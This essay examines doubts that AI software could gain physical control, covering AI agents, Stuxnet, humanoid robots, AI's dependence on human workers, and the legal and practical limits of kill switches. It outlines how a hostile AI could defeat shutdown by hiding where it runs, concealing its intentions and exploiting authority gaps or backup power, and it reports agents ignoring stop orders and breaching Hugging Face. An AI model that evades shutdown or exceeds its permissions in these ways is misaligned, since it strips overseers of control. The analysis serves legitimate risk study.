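# Doubts that software could gain control of the physical world

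## What people doubt, and the terms needed to discuss it

An AI takeover is an outcome in which one or more AI systems gain lasting control over the physical world against people's wishes. Some AI researchers and philosophers regard this as a serious danger. Many other people, including computer scientists, find it hard to believe. Two especially common reactions are that an AI is only software in a computer and that somebody could unplug it. Both reflect a more general difficulty, which is that people who try to work out how a takeover would happen often cannot explain how events would lead from the beginning to the end.

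The disagreement became widely known in 2023, a few months after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. In March, an open letter called for a six-month pause in training more powerful models. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, replied in *Time* magazine that the letter asked for far too little, because he expected a superhumanly smart AI to kill everyone on Earth. Soon afterwards, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most prominent AI scientists, signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

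Several well-informed readers said they could not see how AI could cause human extinction. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who was spending the year at OpenAI working on AI safety, responded to the letter and to Yudkowsky in *If AI scaling is to be shut down* (2023). He wrote that the causal story from training a new model to everyone's death had "a few too many gaps" for him to complete. Michael Shermer, who writes for the magazine *Skeptic*, reported in 2023 that he had read the pessimists' literature and did not see "a pathway from AI to extinction". In *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race* (2023), Noah Smith argued that ChatGPT, Bing "and their ilk" would not end humanity because there was "no plausible mechanism" by which they could. The AI scientist Andrew Ng wrote in *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!* (2023) that he respected the people who had signed the statement but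 struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction.

### Three claims that people run together

A mechanism, in this discussion, is a sequence of steps by which an AI could get from running on computers to physical control. Someone who says that there is no mechanism may mean any of these:

- I cannot imagine a mechanism.
- Nobody has described a convincing mechanism.
- There is a reason why no mechanism exists.

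Someone who says "I cannot imagine a mechanism" has searched only their own mind, while someone who says "nobody has described a convincing mechanism" is referring to a search of what other people have written. Either statement can be true even if a mechanism exists, and its weight as evidence depends on how likely the search was to find one. Only someone who says "there is a reason why no mechanism exists" is making an argument about the world. The argument is about computers, factories, armies and people, and anyone can check whether the reason holds.

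Ng, and Shermer in his 2023 remark, were both reporting on searches they had made. Aaronson's position is more complicated than the much-quoted line about gaps suggests. He added that he could complete the story in his imagination, but that he could equally complete one in which the same model saves the world from "various natural stupidities". His complaint was mostly about probability, because he had no grounds for thinking the first story a thousand or a million times likelier than the second.

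Smith listed six ways humanity could die out fairly quickly, including nuclear war, engineered disease and extermination by robots, and gave a reason why a large language model (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) would not bring about each one. He argued that nobody sensible would let a chatbot's text decide a missile launch, that robots do not act by reading and interpreting text, and that a terrorist who learned from a chatbot how to make a weapon could have found the same method in a library. He added that cults and despots already talk people into destroying themselves, and that everyone would be on guard after a chatbot's first few bad suggestions. Almost all of these arguments depend on the premise that a large language model only talks, and only when a person prompts it. Smith limited his conclusion to such models and allowed that an AI with the full range of human abilities might kill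 us all.

Three years later he withdrew the premise. In *Updated thoughts on AI risk* (2026) Smith wrote that he had probably been right about the models of early 2023, but had overlooked that computer code is also a language, and that language models could learn to write and run it with little human help. He added another route to the old list, in which an AI could disable the software that runs farm machinery and people would starve. He still expects AI to need humans as its agents in the physical world for years, and his greatest worry is not a takeover but a human terrorist who uses AI to design viruses. Because Smith had given a reason for his doubt, he and his readers could see which premise had failed, which would not have been possible if he had only written "I see no pathway".

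Shermer, too, moved from reporting a search to giving reasons. *When It Comes to AI, Think Protopia, Not Dystopia or Utopia*, published in *Skeptic* in July 2024, lists seven. Most concern motives: an AI would have no evolved emotions, no urge to dominate and no wants of its own, and if it did acquire wants, it would also acquire moral ones. These are reasons to think an AI would not try to take over. Fewer of the seven concern what would happen if it did try. They are that technology improves in small steps, so people would see trouble coming and have time to reprogram the machine, and that people clever enough to build such an AI would not be foolish enough to hand it control without testing it.

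### What an AI agent is

How reassuring it is that AI is "only software" depends on what the software can do. The core of a present-day AI system is a model, a very large set of numbers that a program uses to turn an input into an output. A company adjusts these numbers by training the model on text and other data. The model runs on specialised chips in data centres, and people reach it over the internet. A language model by itself produces text and then stops.

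An AI agent is a model together with ordinary software that carries out the instructions the model writes. Suppose someone asks an agent to book a hall for a meeting. The software passes the model the request and a list of available tools, such as a web search, an email account and a payment card. The model writes a line in an agreed format that calls for a search. The software recognises the format, runs the search, and adds the results to the text the model reads next. The model then drafts an email to one of the halls, the software sends it, and the cycle continues until the model writes that it has finished or something stops it. The same model that answers questions in a chat window can send messages and spend money in this way, without any change to the model itself.

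In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) conclude from this that autonomy belongs to the whole arrangement and is not a fixed attribute of the model. They cite two early demonstrations from 2023. In ReAct, a language model alternated between written reasoning and actions in a test environment. In Toolformer, researchers trained a model to decide when to call another program and how to use the result. Sienicki and Sienicki caution that neither result establishes that an agent could reliably operate critical infrastructure. Agents have since become common work tools, and in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) say that coding agents now play a crucial part in building AI itself.

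Cleverness is therefore only one of the things that determine what an agent can bring about. According to Sienicki and Sienicki, an agent's effective power also depends on its autonomy, the resources it can reach, the authority people have delegated to it, how far it can coordinate with other systems and people, and the surroundings and safeguards in which it operates. They offer no formula for combining these factors, and they do not assume that more of any one always means more danger. A mediocre model with wide access might have much more power than a brilliant one with no tools and no readers.

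### Takeover and superintelligence

The philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, describes takeover as AI systems actively seizing power and thereby disempowering humanity. The word "actively" excludes two related dangers. A group of people might use AI to seize power over everyone else, or the spread of AI might make the world so complicated that humans gradually lose control without anyone taking it from them. Usage varies, however. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) calls the current discussion "both diverse and divided", and some writers also count the gradual process as loss of control.

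Bales also distinguishes forms that disempowerment could take. In domination, AI systems hold illegitimate power over people and can make them do what they otherwise would not. In incapacitation, people can no longer build decent lives because they can't get food, shelter or company. In disenfranchisement, people no longer have any say in how civilisation develops, though their daily lives may be comfortable.

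He points out a gap in the quick argument that AI power would leave humans powerless. Illegitimate power *over* someone always comes at that person's expense, but the power *to* do things need not come at anyone's expense. For example, a researcher who cures cancer grows rich and influential, and other people are better off for it. The usual argument that AI systems would seek power concerns power *to*, since money and technology help with almost any goal. To conclude that humans would be disempowered, one needs further premises, such as that the AI wants so much that little remains for anyone else.

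None of these outcomes requires human extinction, but Aaronson, Shermer, Smith and Ng were all writing about extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that an argument for extinction has much more to explain, because human populations live far apart in differing conditions and might still be able to adapt in some ways after a severe disaster. Someone could therefore be right that there is no convincing account of how every human would die, without having given any reason to think takeover is impossible.

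Superintelligence means AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly every mental task, though writers define it somewhat differently. Rendall and colleagues define artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. They reserve "superintelligence" for AI far beyond that level, perhaps as far ahead of us as we are of frogs or fieldmice.

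### The condition, and the difference between possible and probable

The question is what would happen if an AI were hostile and more capable than its opponents. "Hostile" means that the AI works towards a result that people would stop if they could. It need not hate anyone or be conscious. "More capable than its opponents" is a demanding condition, because the opponents include governments, companies and armies. Bales notes that they would also include any AI systems humans still controlled, which might narrow the gap even if each was weaker than the hostile AI.

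To ask what follows from the condition is not to predict that it will come true. Bales himself guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably, and he judges the case for the more radical kinds of takeover speculative and unsettled. Shermer's reasons about motives belong here as well: if they are correct, the condition will probably never hold. The probability of takeover is then a product:

P(takeover) = P(condition) × P(success, given the condition)

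If, for illustration, the condition had a 5% chance of being met, and takeover then had a 40% chance of succeeding, the overall chance of takeover would be 2%. Someone could think a hostile superintelligence would very likely win and still think takeover unlikely, or the reverse.

Showing that takeover is possible shows only that the second factor is greater than zero, not that it is large. The roboticist Alan Winfield, whom *Skeptic* quotes, makes this point by listing what would all have to happen. People would have to build an AI equal to a human; the AI would have to understand how it works, and then improve itself into a superintelligence; it would have to start consuming resources, by accident or from malice; and people would have to fail to shut it down. Winfield concludes that the risk, "while not impossible, is improbable".

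The probability of such a chain depends heavily on the probability of each step. If five steps each have a one-in-two chance, given the steps before, the chance of all five is about 3%. If each has a nine-in-ten chance, it is about 59%. Winfield gives no figures for the steps, so his chain alone does not establish that the outcome is "improbable". Even if one route is improbable, the outcome may not be if several routes lead to it. The condition that an AI is hostile and more capable than its opponents also grants almost everything in his list, leaving only the question of whether people would fail to pull the plug.

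Conversely, Sienicki and Sienicki insist that evidence for one step of a pathway is not evidence for the whole of it, so breaking into a computer network does not show that an agent could hold a country. Aaronson keeps the two ideas apart. In an earlier post of March 2023, *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, he gave a chance of around 2% that the race to build generative AI would play a central causal role in human extinction, and a similar or even higher chance that it would play a central role in saving humanity.

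One common reply to the doubt that software could gain control of the physical world is a detailed scenario, which shows that takeover is possible if each of its steps holds up. Another is an analogy to chess, where a weaker player can expect to lose even without foreseeing the moves that will beat them. The analogy is instead about how probable takeover is, and it doesn't require a scenario.

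## "It is only in a computer": can software act on the physical world?

Written out in full, the reaction that an AI is "only in a computer" is an argument:

- Software only outputs symbols, such as text and numbers.
- Gaining control of anything physical takes a body.
- Therefore, software cannot gain control of anything physical.

*AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) lists a version of this objection among other common ones, as "AI doesn't have a Body and so can't Hurt Us". Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, answers that anyone with internet access can easily affect the world through hired help, digital currencies and connected devices. That is true, but it leaves open how much an AI could do through each of these channels, since affecting the world can mean anything from ordering a pizza to running a country.

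Software outputs only symbols, but a symbol in a computer is physically a pattern of voltages, and its effect depends on the device that receives it. The same number can change a few pixels when a program sends it to a screen, or speed up a motor when it goes to a motor controller. Similarly, a brain outputs only nerve signals and needs muscles to lift a cup.

The premise about bodies is ambiguous. If it means that an AI would need a body of its own, it is false, because an AI could direct others to act, as presidents do without driving tanks themselves. If it means only that some machine or person has to do what the AI directs, it is true, but it gives no reason to think an AI could not gain control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and notes that a political party or a school teacher can be in control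 without any physical means of intervening. They do need a loop of sensing what is going on, deciding what to do and intervening, with enough capacity to overcome obstacles. The parts of that loop can be in different places and belong to different people. Whether an AI could gain control therefore depends on which machines and people would act on its output, and how much they could get done.

### Industrial controllers

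Factories, power stations and waterworks use industrial controllers, small computers that read sensors and adjust valves and motors. Changing a controller's program changes what the equipment does. The best-known case is Stuxnet, malicious software probably aimed at the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran.

Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, compared analysts' findings about Stuxnet's code with inspectors' reports on the plant. Natanz enriched uranium in centrifuges, aluminium tubes that spin about a thousand times a second, and electronic converters set the speed of their motors. Stuxnet took over the controller that ran the converters. In one attack it raised the speed setting to 1,410 turns a second, close to the speed at which the tubes fly apart, and returned the system to normal after 15 minutes.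 About 27 days later it lowered the setting towards two turns a second for 50 minutes, then brought it back up. After another 27 days the cycle began again. During each attack it shut off warnings to the operators. The plant's control systems had no internet connection, so somebody probably carried the code in on a removable drive, perhaps without knowing it.

In late 2009 or early 2010, Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges at a plant that had held 8,692 at its peak. Albright and colleagues thought Stuxnet was a reasonable but uncertain explanation. Centrifuges of this type broke at rates of up to 10% a year anyway, and they could not confirm that the plant used the kinds of converter the code searched for. They added that if the goal was to destroy every centrifuge, Stuxnet failed.

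So code can probably wreck machinery even in a plant that is cut off from the internet. But people wrote Stuxnet, and if Natanz was the target, they knew details of its equipment that the international inspectors did not. Wrecking machinery is also easier than running it, and a takeover would require lasting control. An attacker who breaks a thousand centrifuges sets back someone else's programme but gains no uranium.

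### Vehicles and robots

Some companies have deliberately put AI in control of their vehicles and robots. Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities, and its software uses sensor readings to steer and brake. According to HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*, Amazon has a single AI model running on 500 robots.

Software can move heavy objects, as driverless taxis show. But a program that drives a taxi does nothing else, and a hostile AI agent would have to get into the taxi company's computers before it could control the cars.

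### Money and hired help

An AI with money could pay for physical work. A reader commenting on an article in Understanding AI, journalist Timothy B. Lee's newsletter, wrote that they could earn money in any number of remote jobs and use it to hire people in cities they would never visit. An AI agent that could do the same jobs could hire the same people, who would not need to know who or what was paying them.

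Lee answered arguments of this kind by asking what the money would buy. He imagined an AI with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million workers at keyboards trying to build an army. In most rich countries it would need a permit for a large factory, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive. Some of the workers would guess what they were building and report it. On a deserted island, the AI would have to build ports and airports first, and the US government would probably notice the deliveries. Small secret workshops around the world could make small arms, but not the heavy equipment needed for a global war. Lee concluded that anyone who tried this without a state's backing would be "noticed and stopped" long before becoming a global threat, though he granted that a superintelligence might think of something he could not.

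These are good reasons to doubt that software could build a rival army in secret, but they apply less to purchases that look ordinary, such as computer time, courier deliveries or a month of somebody's work.

It is less clear how well AI agents can earn money. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, wrote in January that she did not think AI had reached AGI. One of her examples was that Claude Opus 4.5, then among the most capable models, could not yet run a vending machine at a profit. She attributed such failures on long, open-ended projects to weaknesses in learning on the job and in long-term memory. The example is now eleven months old and may no longer hold.

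### People who act on words

People also do things without pay, because someone has persuaded, frightened or ordered them. In Nautilus' *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (2020), an excerpt from his book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord calls it a major misconception that an AI would need robots to seize control. He writes that those who did the greatest harm in the past did not owe their power to physical strength. Genghis Khan, Stalin and Hitler came to rule vast territories because they could talk millions of other people into fighting for them. Ord infers that an AI that could entice or coerce people would not need robots.

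His examples show that words can set armies moving, but they are weaker evidence that an AI's words would. All three men could meet their lieutenants in person, reward them and have them killed, and historians write little about the many would-be conquerors who talked and got nowhere. In another comment thread on Understanding AI, Lee argues that people are easiest to persuade when they trust the speaker and feel connected to them, and that talking face to face works better than a phone call or a text. An AI, he says, "starts off with no friends". He adds that if a stranger began asking several people at one company oddly specific questions, the company would notice the pattern and tell its staff not to talk. A reader responded by asking whether large organisations had proved that good at resisting phishing, the fraudulent messages that trick employees into handing over access. Lee was also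 writing when chatbots were still new, and an AI that millions of people already talked to every day would not start off as a stranger.

It may be easier for an AI to give people orders than to persuade them, because people who are used to taking instructions from a system don't need to like them. Another of Lee's readers on Understanding AI gave the example of an Amazon warehouse, where workers pick and pack items as the software directs. If an AI had broken into that software, the workers couldn't tell. Drivers similarly go where Google Maps sends them. Lee thought these were good examples but had trouble seeing how traffic jams and swarms of consumer drones would lead to taking over the world. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* describes closer direction of workers as a way to raise productivity. Manual workers would wear phones with cameras and microphones, and an AI would watch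 them work and give each of them specific advice in real time.

Cotra and Lee discuss the extreme case in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*. Lee agreed that an AI could in theory run a whole society by giving people cameras and earpieces and telling them exactly what to do, and that this would be possible a decade or more before robots could do everything people can. He hoped that people would not put up with it. But this concedes that the premise about bodies fails, because the bodies an AI would need to act in the world could be other people's.

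### The work that AI still needs people to do

Lee's stronger argument is that an AI would lose its own power supply if it killed the workers who keep it running. AI runs on chips that need electricity and maintenance, and people do much of the physical work that provides both. In 2023, in a passage that a reader quotes on Understanding AI, he wrote that few if any robots had the agility and dexterity to fix overhead power lines or underground cables, drive delivery trucks or replace failing servers.

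He developed the argument in his conversation with Cotra. He said that robots can dance because dancing is "just physics", but that picking something up without crushing it takes exactly the right amount of force, and no robot hand has the touch sensors and fine control of a human hand. He is equally worried about durability. A human body can work for decades in many conditions, while a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week will never pay for itself. Six years earlier, he had watched small delivery robots bring lunch to people at George Mason University and wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. The robots worked fine, but they still have not spread everywhere.

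Lee also doubts that AI systems would have the knowledge they needed. If everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, he thinks the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. The work is also spread around the world. If a mine in Chile supplies a necessary material, somebody has to be there to do the 1% of the job that the robots can't.

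Lee and Cotra were forecasting what Cotra calls self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems and supporting machinery that could keep making more copies of themselves if every human died. Lee put the chance of this within 20 years at less than 10%, with a median of 50 years and a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens. Cotra thought it more likely than not within ten years. She expects companies to train AI on the chip workers' unwritten knowledge because doing so is profitable, and expects more capable systems to work out the rest from textbooks and trial and error. She also thinks a superintelligence might do without humanoid robots by directing laboratory research towards tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee replied that developing such a technology could itself take decades.

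Much of their disagreement is about whether robots are limited more by their hardware or their software. Cotra suspects software is the greater limit. If she is right, better AI would make existing robots more useful, even without better hardware.

### Robots at the end of 2026

Lee said he would take a rapid increase in the number of humanoid robots, even mediocre ones, as a sign that he was wrong.

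The number of humanoid robots is rising fast, although nobody knows it exactly. The research firm Counterpoint counted more than 22,000 shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year before. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) also gives another firm's count of 19,100 and a Chinese industry alliance's figure of over 30,000 for Chinese makers alone. Counterpoint counted another 16,000 shipped in the third quarter, which HumanoidMegaHub reports took the year's total past 38,000.

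Few of these robots do the kind of work that keeps AI running. Yang (2026), in *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速*, gives Counterpoint's breakdown for the first half of the year. More than 60% went to entertainment, research, education and collecting training data, and about 19% to guiding visitors and helping shoppers. Manufacturing took 13% and logistics 5%, which comes to about 4,000 robots in six months. Theme parks, shops and other public venues accounted for most of the growth in the third quarter. Industrial buyers are cautious. Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026) describes a warehouse company's four-year plan, which depends on successful trials. The Star's *Robots that walk and talk are coming to car factories* (2026) includes warnings from experts that the promised efficiency gains may not appear.

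Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* explains that the Californian company has added cameras to the palms and touch sensors to the fingertips of its latest robot, which begins to address the problem of robot hands. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that the company's robots had to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds in 30 homes that were new to them. They completed the whole task in 56% of trials, compared with 9% when they used a model that Figure had trained without its data on human behaviour.

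A robot that finishes only 56% of its household chores is not ready to repair power lines. But better training data raised that rate from 9%, which supports Cotra's view that lack of intelligence is the main thing holding robots back. Towels tolerate imprecise handling, though, and the result is weak evidence about durability or the cost of repair.

Lee expects it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a good prototype to between 100 million and a billion affordable robots. For a rough comparison, suppose makers ship 50,000 humanoid robots in 2026 and double their output every year. They would have made 100 million in total by the end of 2036. If output quadrupled every year, as it nearly did between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, they would reach that total in 2032. Neither rate is a forecast, and the totals don't subtract robots that break down in the meantime.

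### What the dependence limits

As long as AI needs people, it has a reason not to kill them all. Cotra points out that AI systems would have to become self-sufficient first, or they would fail too. A hostile AI that planned ahead might keep people alive and working, and might hide its intentions until it needed fewer of them. Dependence on people would not deter an AI that did not plan that far ahead or did not care whether it survived, but such an AI would not gain lasting control.

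Cotra finds it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep control of it while people still did key physical tasks for them. Dictators also depend on other people to grow their food and maintain their power stations. This dependence does not show that software cannot act physically, or that a takeover would have to wait for better robots. Bales would call this kind of takeover domination, and it could begin long before an AI would benefit from human extinction.

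The people an AI depended on would have some power over it, because they could refuse to work. To use that power they would have to know what was going on and act together, possibly despite threats or bribes. It would be harder for an AI to prevent this among millions of workers than among a few hundred. Cotra guesses that AI needs tens of millions of people today, and Lee did not dispute it. Once the number falls to thousands or hundreds, she says, an AI might be able to rely on a small group of coerced people or willing defectors. She would like someone to map the whole of AI production, including the factories and power plants, count how many people it still needs and track that number over time. Such a count would show how quickly AI's dependence on people is shrinking.

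## "Just unplug it": what the objection assumes

In 2016 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, responded to the idea that an AI could drive humanity extinct by asking whether people wouldn't notice and "then go about turning these computers off". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) quotes the remark as an example of a common line of thought. President Trump made a similar point when he said that we "always have something to stop them", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Schmidt has since called AI an existential risk, but he worries about people misusing it, so he may still believe that an AI could be turned off.

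This objection is better than the objection that AI is only in a computer. Those who raise it accept that software might do physical harm, but they point out that computers need electricity, which people control.

### Where the objection is right

Switching off one computer is easy. In September 2026, Hall asked several experts what an emergency stop for AI would involve, for *What even is an AI kill switch?*. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the American policy research organisation RAND, said that if a company controls the servers that run a model, cutting their power or network connection may be enough. He called a local cutoff switch "probably technically trivial", since "you literally unplug a cable", and thought local measures could be enough for the kinds of incident that had happened so far.

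Fortune (2026) describes how Summer Yue, whose job at Meta is to make sure AI agents behave properly, saw her own agent start deleting her emails in bulk. She had told it not to act without her approval, and it ignored her repeated instructions to stop. She then did the digital equivalent of pulling the plug.

Vermeer said doing the same on a global scale would be "an almost impossible thing to do". There are a great many cables to unplug, and they belong to different companies under different governments. Mark Nitzberg, who directs an AI research centre at Berkeley, told Hall that a factory has one big switch that shuts off every machine, but for AI such a switch is more an aspiration than a reality. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, thinks the word "switch" is misleading for such a tangle of connected technologies.

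### Five assumptions

It takes several assumptions to get from "people can switch off a computer" to "people would stop a hostile AI":

- People know which machines the AI is running on.
- They notice the danger while there is still time to act.
- Somebody has the authority to order a shutdown.
- The people who would have to act are willing to bear the cost.
- The AI has not prepared for the attempt.

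Yue's case seems to have met all five conditions. The agent was her own, she could see her emails disappearing, she needed nobody's permission to stop it, and she lost little by doing so. Nothing in Fortune's account suggests that the agent had prepared to resist. A larger emergency might meet none of these conditions.

Vermeer's methods work only if the defenders know where the AI is running. This may be easy for the biggest training projects, because they take up enormous buildings. But Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that running a model takes far less computing power than training it. The places that could run a given model are therefore smaller, less visible and more numerous than those that could have trained it.

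Nitzberg suggested that manufacturers could build every data-centre chip to work only while it receives a regular message from the authorities, perhaps once a minute. Nobody would need to find a particular machine, because all of them would stop when the messages stopped. The proposal would not affect chips already installed without this feature.

Schmidt assumed that people would notice, but Nitzberg said they might have to decide whether to pull the lever before they had all the information. Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, thinks companies need to settle in advance how they will respond when something goes wrong. Axios reports that OpenAI wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", in which one AI system monitors others and can trigger a response. That would save time, but people would then be relying on the monitoring system to recognise the danger.

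### Who may cut the power

Colgan and colleagues, a group of political scientists, examined what would happen if the United States government decided that an AI had escaped its operator's control and that somebody had to cut its electricity. They concluded that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power quickly.

They treat cutting the power as the last of six responses, because it is the least precise and costs the most. Before that, the company running the AI could detect the problem, and it or its cloud provider could disconnect the AI from the network and cancel its passwords. The developer could shut down the model. The operator of the data centre could shut down the building, or the authorities could force internet companies to cut it off. If private firms did not act voluntarily, the realistic way to force a shutdown would be through the courts.

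The last step is difficult mostly for legal reasons. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a* (2026) explains that the rules for the American grid were not designed for cases where an industrial site must be disconnected urgently because of what its computers are doing to people thousands of miles away. Officials might eventually get a court order, but not necessarily soon enough.

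Disconnecting a data centre from the grid would not necessarily turn it off, either, because data centres have backup power to keep them running through a blackout. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and went on working. The American government has relied on this backup power. During a heatwave in July, the Energy Department told data centres on the East Coast to switch to their own generators and leave more of the grid's power for air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). In October, an emergency order allowed a power distributor to direct large customers to backup supplies if necessary (Combs, 2026, *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*). Officials can thus get a data centre off the grid in some emergencies, but these orders were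 meant to save electricity, and the computers could stay on.

Backup power only delays a shutdown. Generators run out of fuel, and anyone who can get into the building can switch them off. Colgan and colleagues say that people might also quickly disregard the legal obstacles in an emergency that threatened civilisation. Their paper covers only the United States and considers a less extreme case, a moderately dangerous system on hardware that somebody can identify. A president who was sure that an AI was about to take over the country would probably send soldiers to the data centre before the legal questions were settled. But the president would have to be sure, and an attempted takeover might look like a moderate problem for most of its course.

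### The AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would settle part of the question of authority. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require companies to keep the technical ability to stop their most powerful AI systems, and to report serious incidents within 15 days of learning of them. Such incidents include an AI interfering with a lawful order to shut it down, pursuing a goal that its developer did not intend, or unintentionally causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The Secretary of Homeland Security, after determining that an incident had occurred, could order the company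 to take proportionate action, up to a full shutdown. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime, and defying it could cost up to $20 million a day.

These powers would apply only to AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to train, that the company offers to others, and that earned it at least $500 million in the previous year. Incidents during structured testing would not count. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face breach began during such a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released.

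Colgan and colleagues give the example of a medium-sized firm that licenses a powerful model, adapts it and runs it on rented machines. The firm's revenue would probably be too low for the bill to cover it. The model's developer might well be covered, but under the licence in the example it has no control over the adapted agent or the hardware. Colgan and colleagues think current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop an AI and give too little attention to how anyone would carry out the decision. The bill requires a working off switch, but its emergency orders go to the AI company, and it gives the government no new power over the electricity supply.

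In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest post, wanted Congress to pass it before the new members arrive in January. In the Senate, John Kennedy planned his own kill switch bill, but there was no timetable for a vote, Stanciuc (2026) reported in September in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier (2026) finds it "dangerously unclear" who would order a shutdown, what it would cover and when it would be justified.

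### What it would cost to switch off

Someone with the authority and means to shut a system down may still not want to. Vermeer told Hall that "the incentives are just not aligned to use a kill switch", even in a simple case where one is trivial to build. He said a company that shuts down its system disrupts its own operations and loses ground to its competitors. The Kill Switch Act would change those incentives somewhat, since a large fine would make refusal expensive. It would also require the Secretary, when writing the rules, to consider the risk of a shutdown disrupting critical infrastructure.

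The size of that disruption would depend on how much people rely on the AI. MIRI's March 2025 essay *Takeover Not Required* gives the example of a hospital. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants developers to stop before AI becomes too powerful to control, but the essay gives only its author's views.) Suppose a hospital saves a hundred lives a week, then starts using AI and saves two hundred. Going back to the old methods would look to everyone like letting a hundred patients die each week, although nobody had thought the old hospital was a scandal. The essay predicts that each new generation of AI will be harder to give up in this way.

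It also cites the harm done by past blackouts. One in 2003 affected some 50 million people and may have killed 90, and about 700 people died when the Texas grid failed in 2021. Those blackouts cut off electricity to everyone in an area, and switching off a few data centres would normally do much less harm. The figures become relevant if hospitals, power companies and banks can no longer work without the AI in question, or if nobody knows which data centres to switch off and the only option left is to cut power to a whole region.

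### Five conditions at 90% each

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five assumptions has a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others. The chances multiply, as in Winfield's chain of steps towards a takeover, so the unplugging plan has only about a 59% chance of working.

The assumptions are connected. If people doubted that the danger was real, they would raise the alarm later, officials would be less sure of their authority, and a shutdown would look harder to justify. Such connections do not always make the plan less likely to work. Suppose each of the five assumptions failed one time in ten. The plan would work nine times in ten if they always failed together, but only half the time if no two ever did.

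Besides connecting the failures, a hostile AI would lower the 90% chance that each assumption is true. People get figures like that from experience with faults and accidents, which are not timed to avoid the people who could fix them. An AI trying to keep running would benefit from any of the five failures, so it would have a reason to make each one more likely, and it would need only one. If it reduced the chance of a single assumption being true from 90% to 10% and left the others unchanged, the chance that all five were true would fall from 59% to about 7%.

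The danger that everything fails together is greatest where people rely on a backup. If the operator of a data centre refuses to shut it down, for example, a court can order the shutdown. Colgan and colleagues list four ways in which every response short of cutting the power could fail. The developer could be unwilling to act or unable to act, its systems could be compromised, or people could fail to agree quickly enough that the AI was out of control. If each had a one-in-ten chance and they were independent, all four would happen together only once in 10,000 cases. But Colgan and colleagues conclude that the combination is "not a conjunction of bad luck", because a capable and hostile AI would benefit from all four failures and try to bring them about.

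This does not show that the AI would succeed, since it might be too weak to influence any of these things. In that case, the figures for ordinary accidents would be about right. But those figures don't show that a much more capable opponent would fail, because they are based on the assumption that there is no opponent.

### The argument from checkpoints

Some sceptics do not rely on a single plug. Swoboda and colleagues collected arguments of this kind from books and the popular press, and put them together as the "checkpoints for intervention" argument:

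- Before a superintelligence could threaten humanity, it would have to pass several checkpoints.
- These include people's decisions to build it, to give up control of the resources it needs, to automate the whole economy and to let it have weapons of mass destruction. The last is people's ability to shut it down.
- At each checkpoint, people have an opportunity to intervene.
- Therefore, people can prevent the threat by making the right decisions.

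The psychologist Steven Pinker focuses on the decision to build the machine. His advice about a malevolent and tamperproof "Doomsday Computer" is "don't build one". Others stress that AI still depends on human labour.

This argument has an advantage over the simple plan to pull the plug, because that plan needs five things to go right, while this argument needs people to succeed only once. If there were five independent checkpoints, each with an even chance of stopping the AI, it would get past all of them only about 3% of the time. But a single cause could make several checkpoints fail. People who did not recognise that an AI was dangerous, for example, would let it through all of them.

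Swoboda and colleagues find the later checkpoints unconvincing. They argue that a superintelligence, which is by definition far better than people at planning and persuasion, would expect an attempt to switch it off and prepare for it. That seems right for an AI so far ahead of people, but it is less clear how far the argument applies to one that is only somewhat more capable. Better planning also helps only if a good plan exists.

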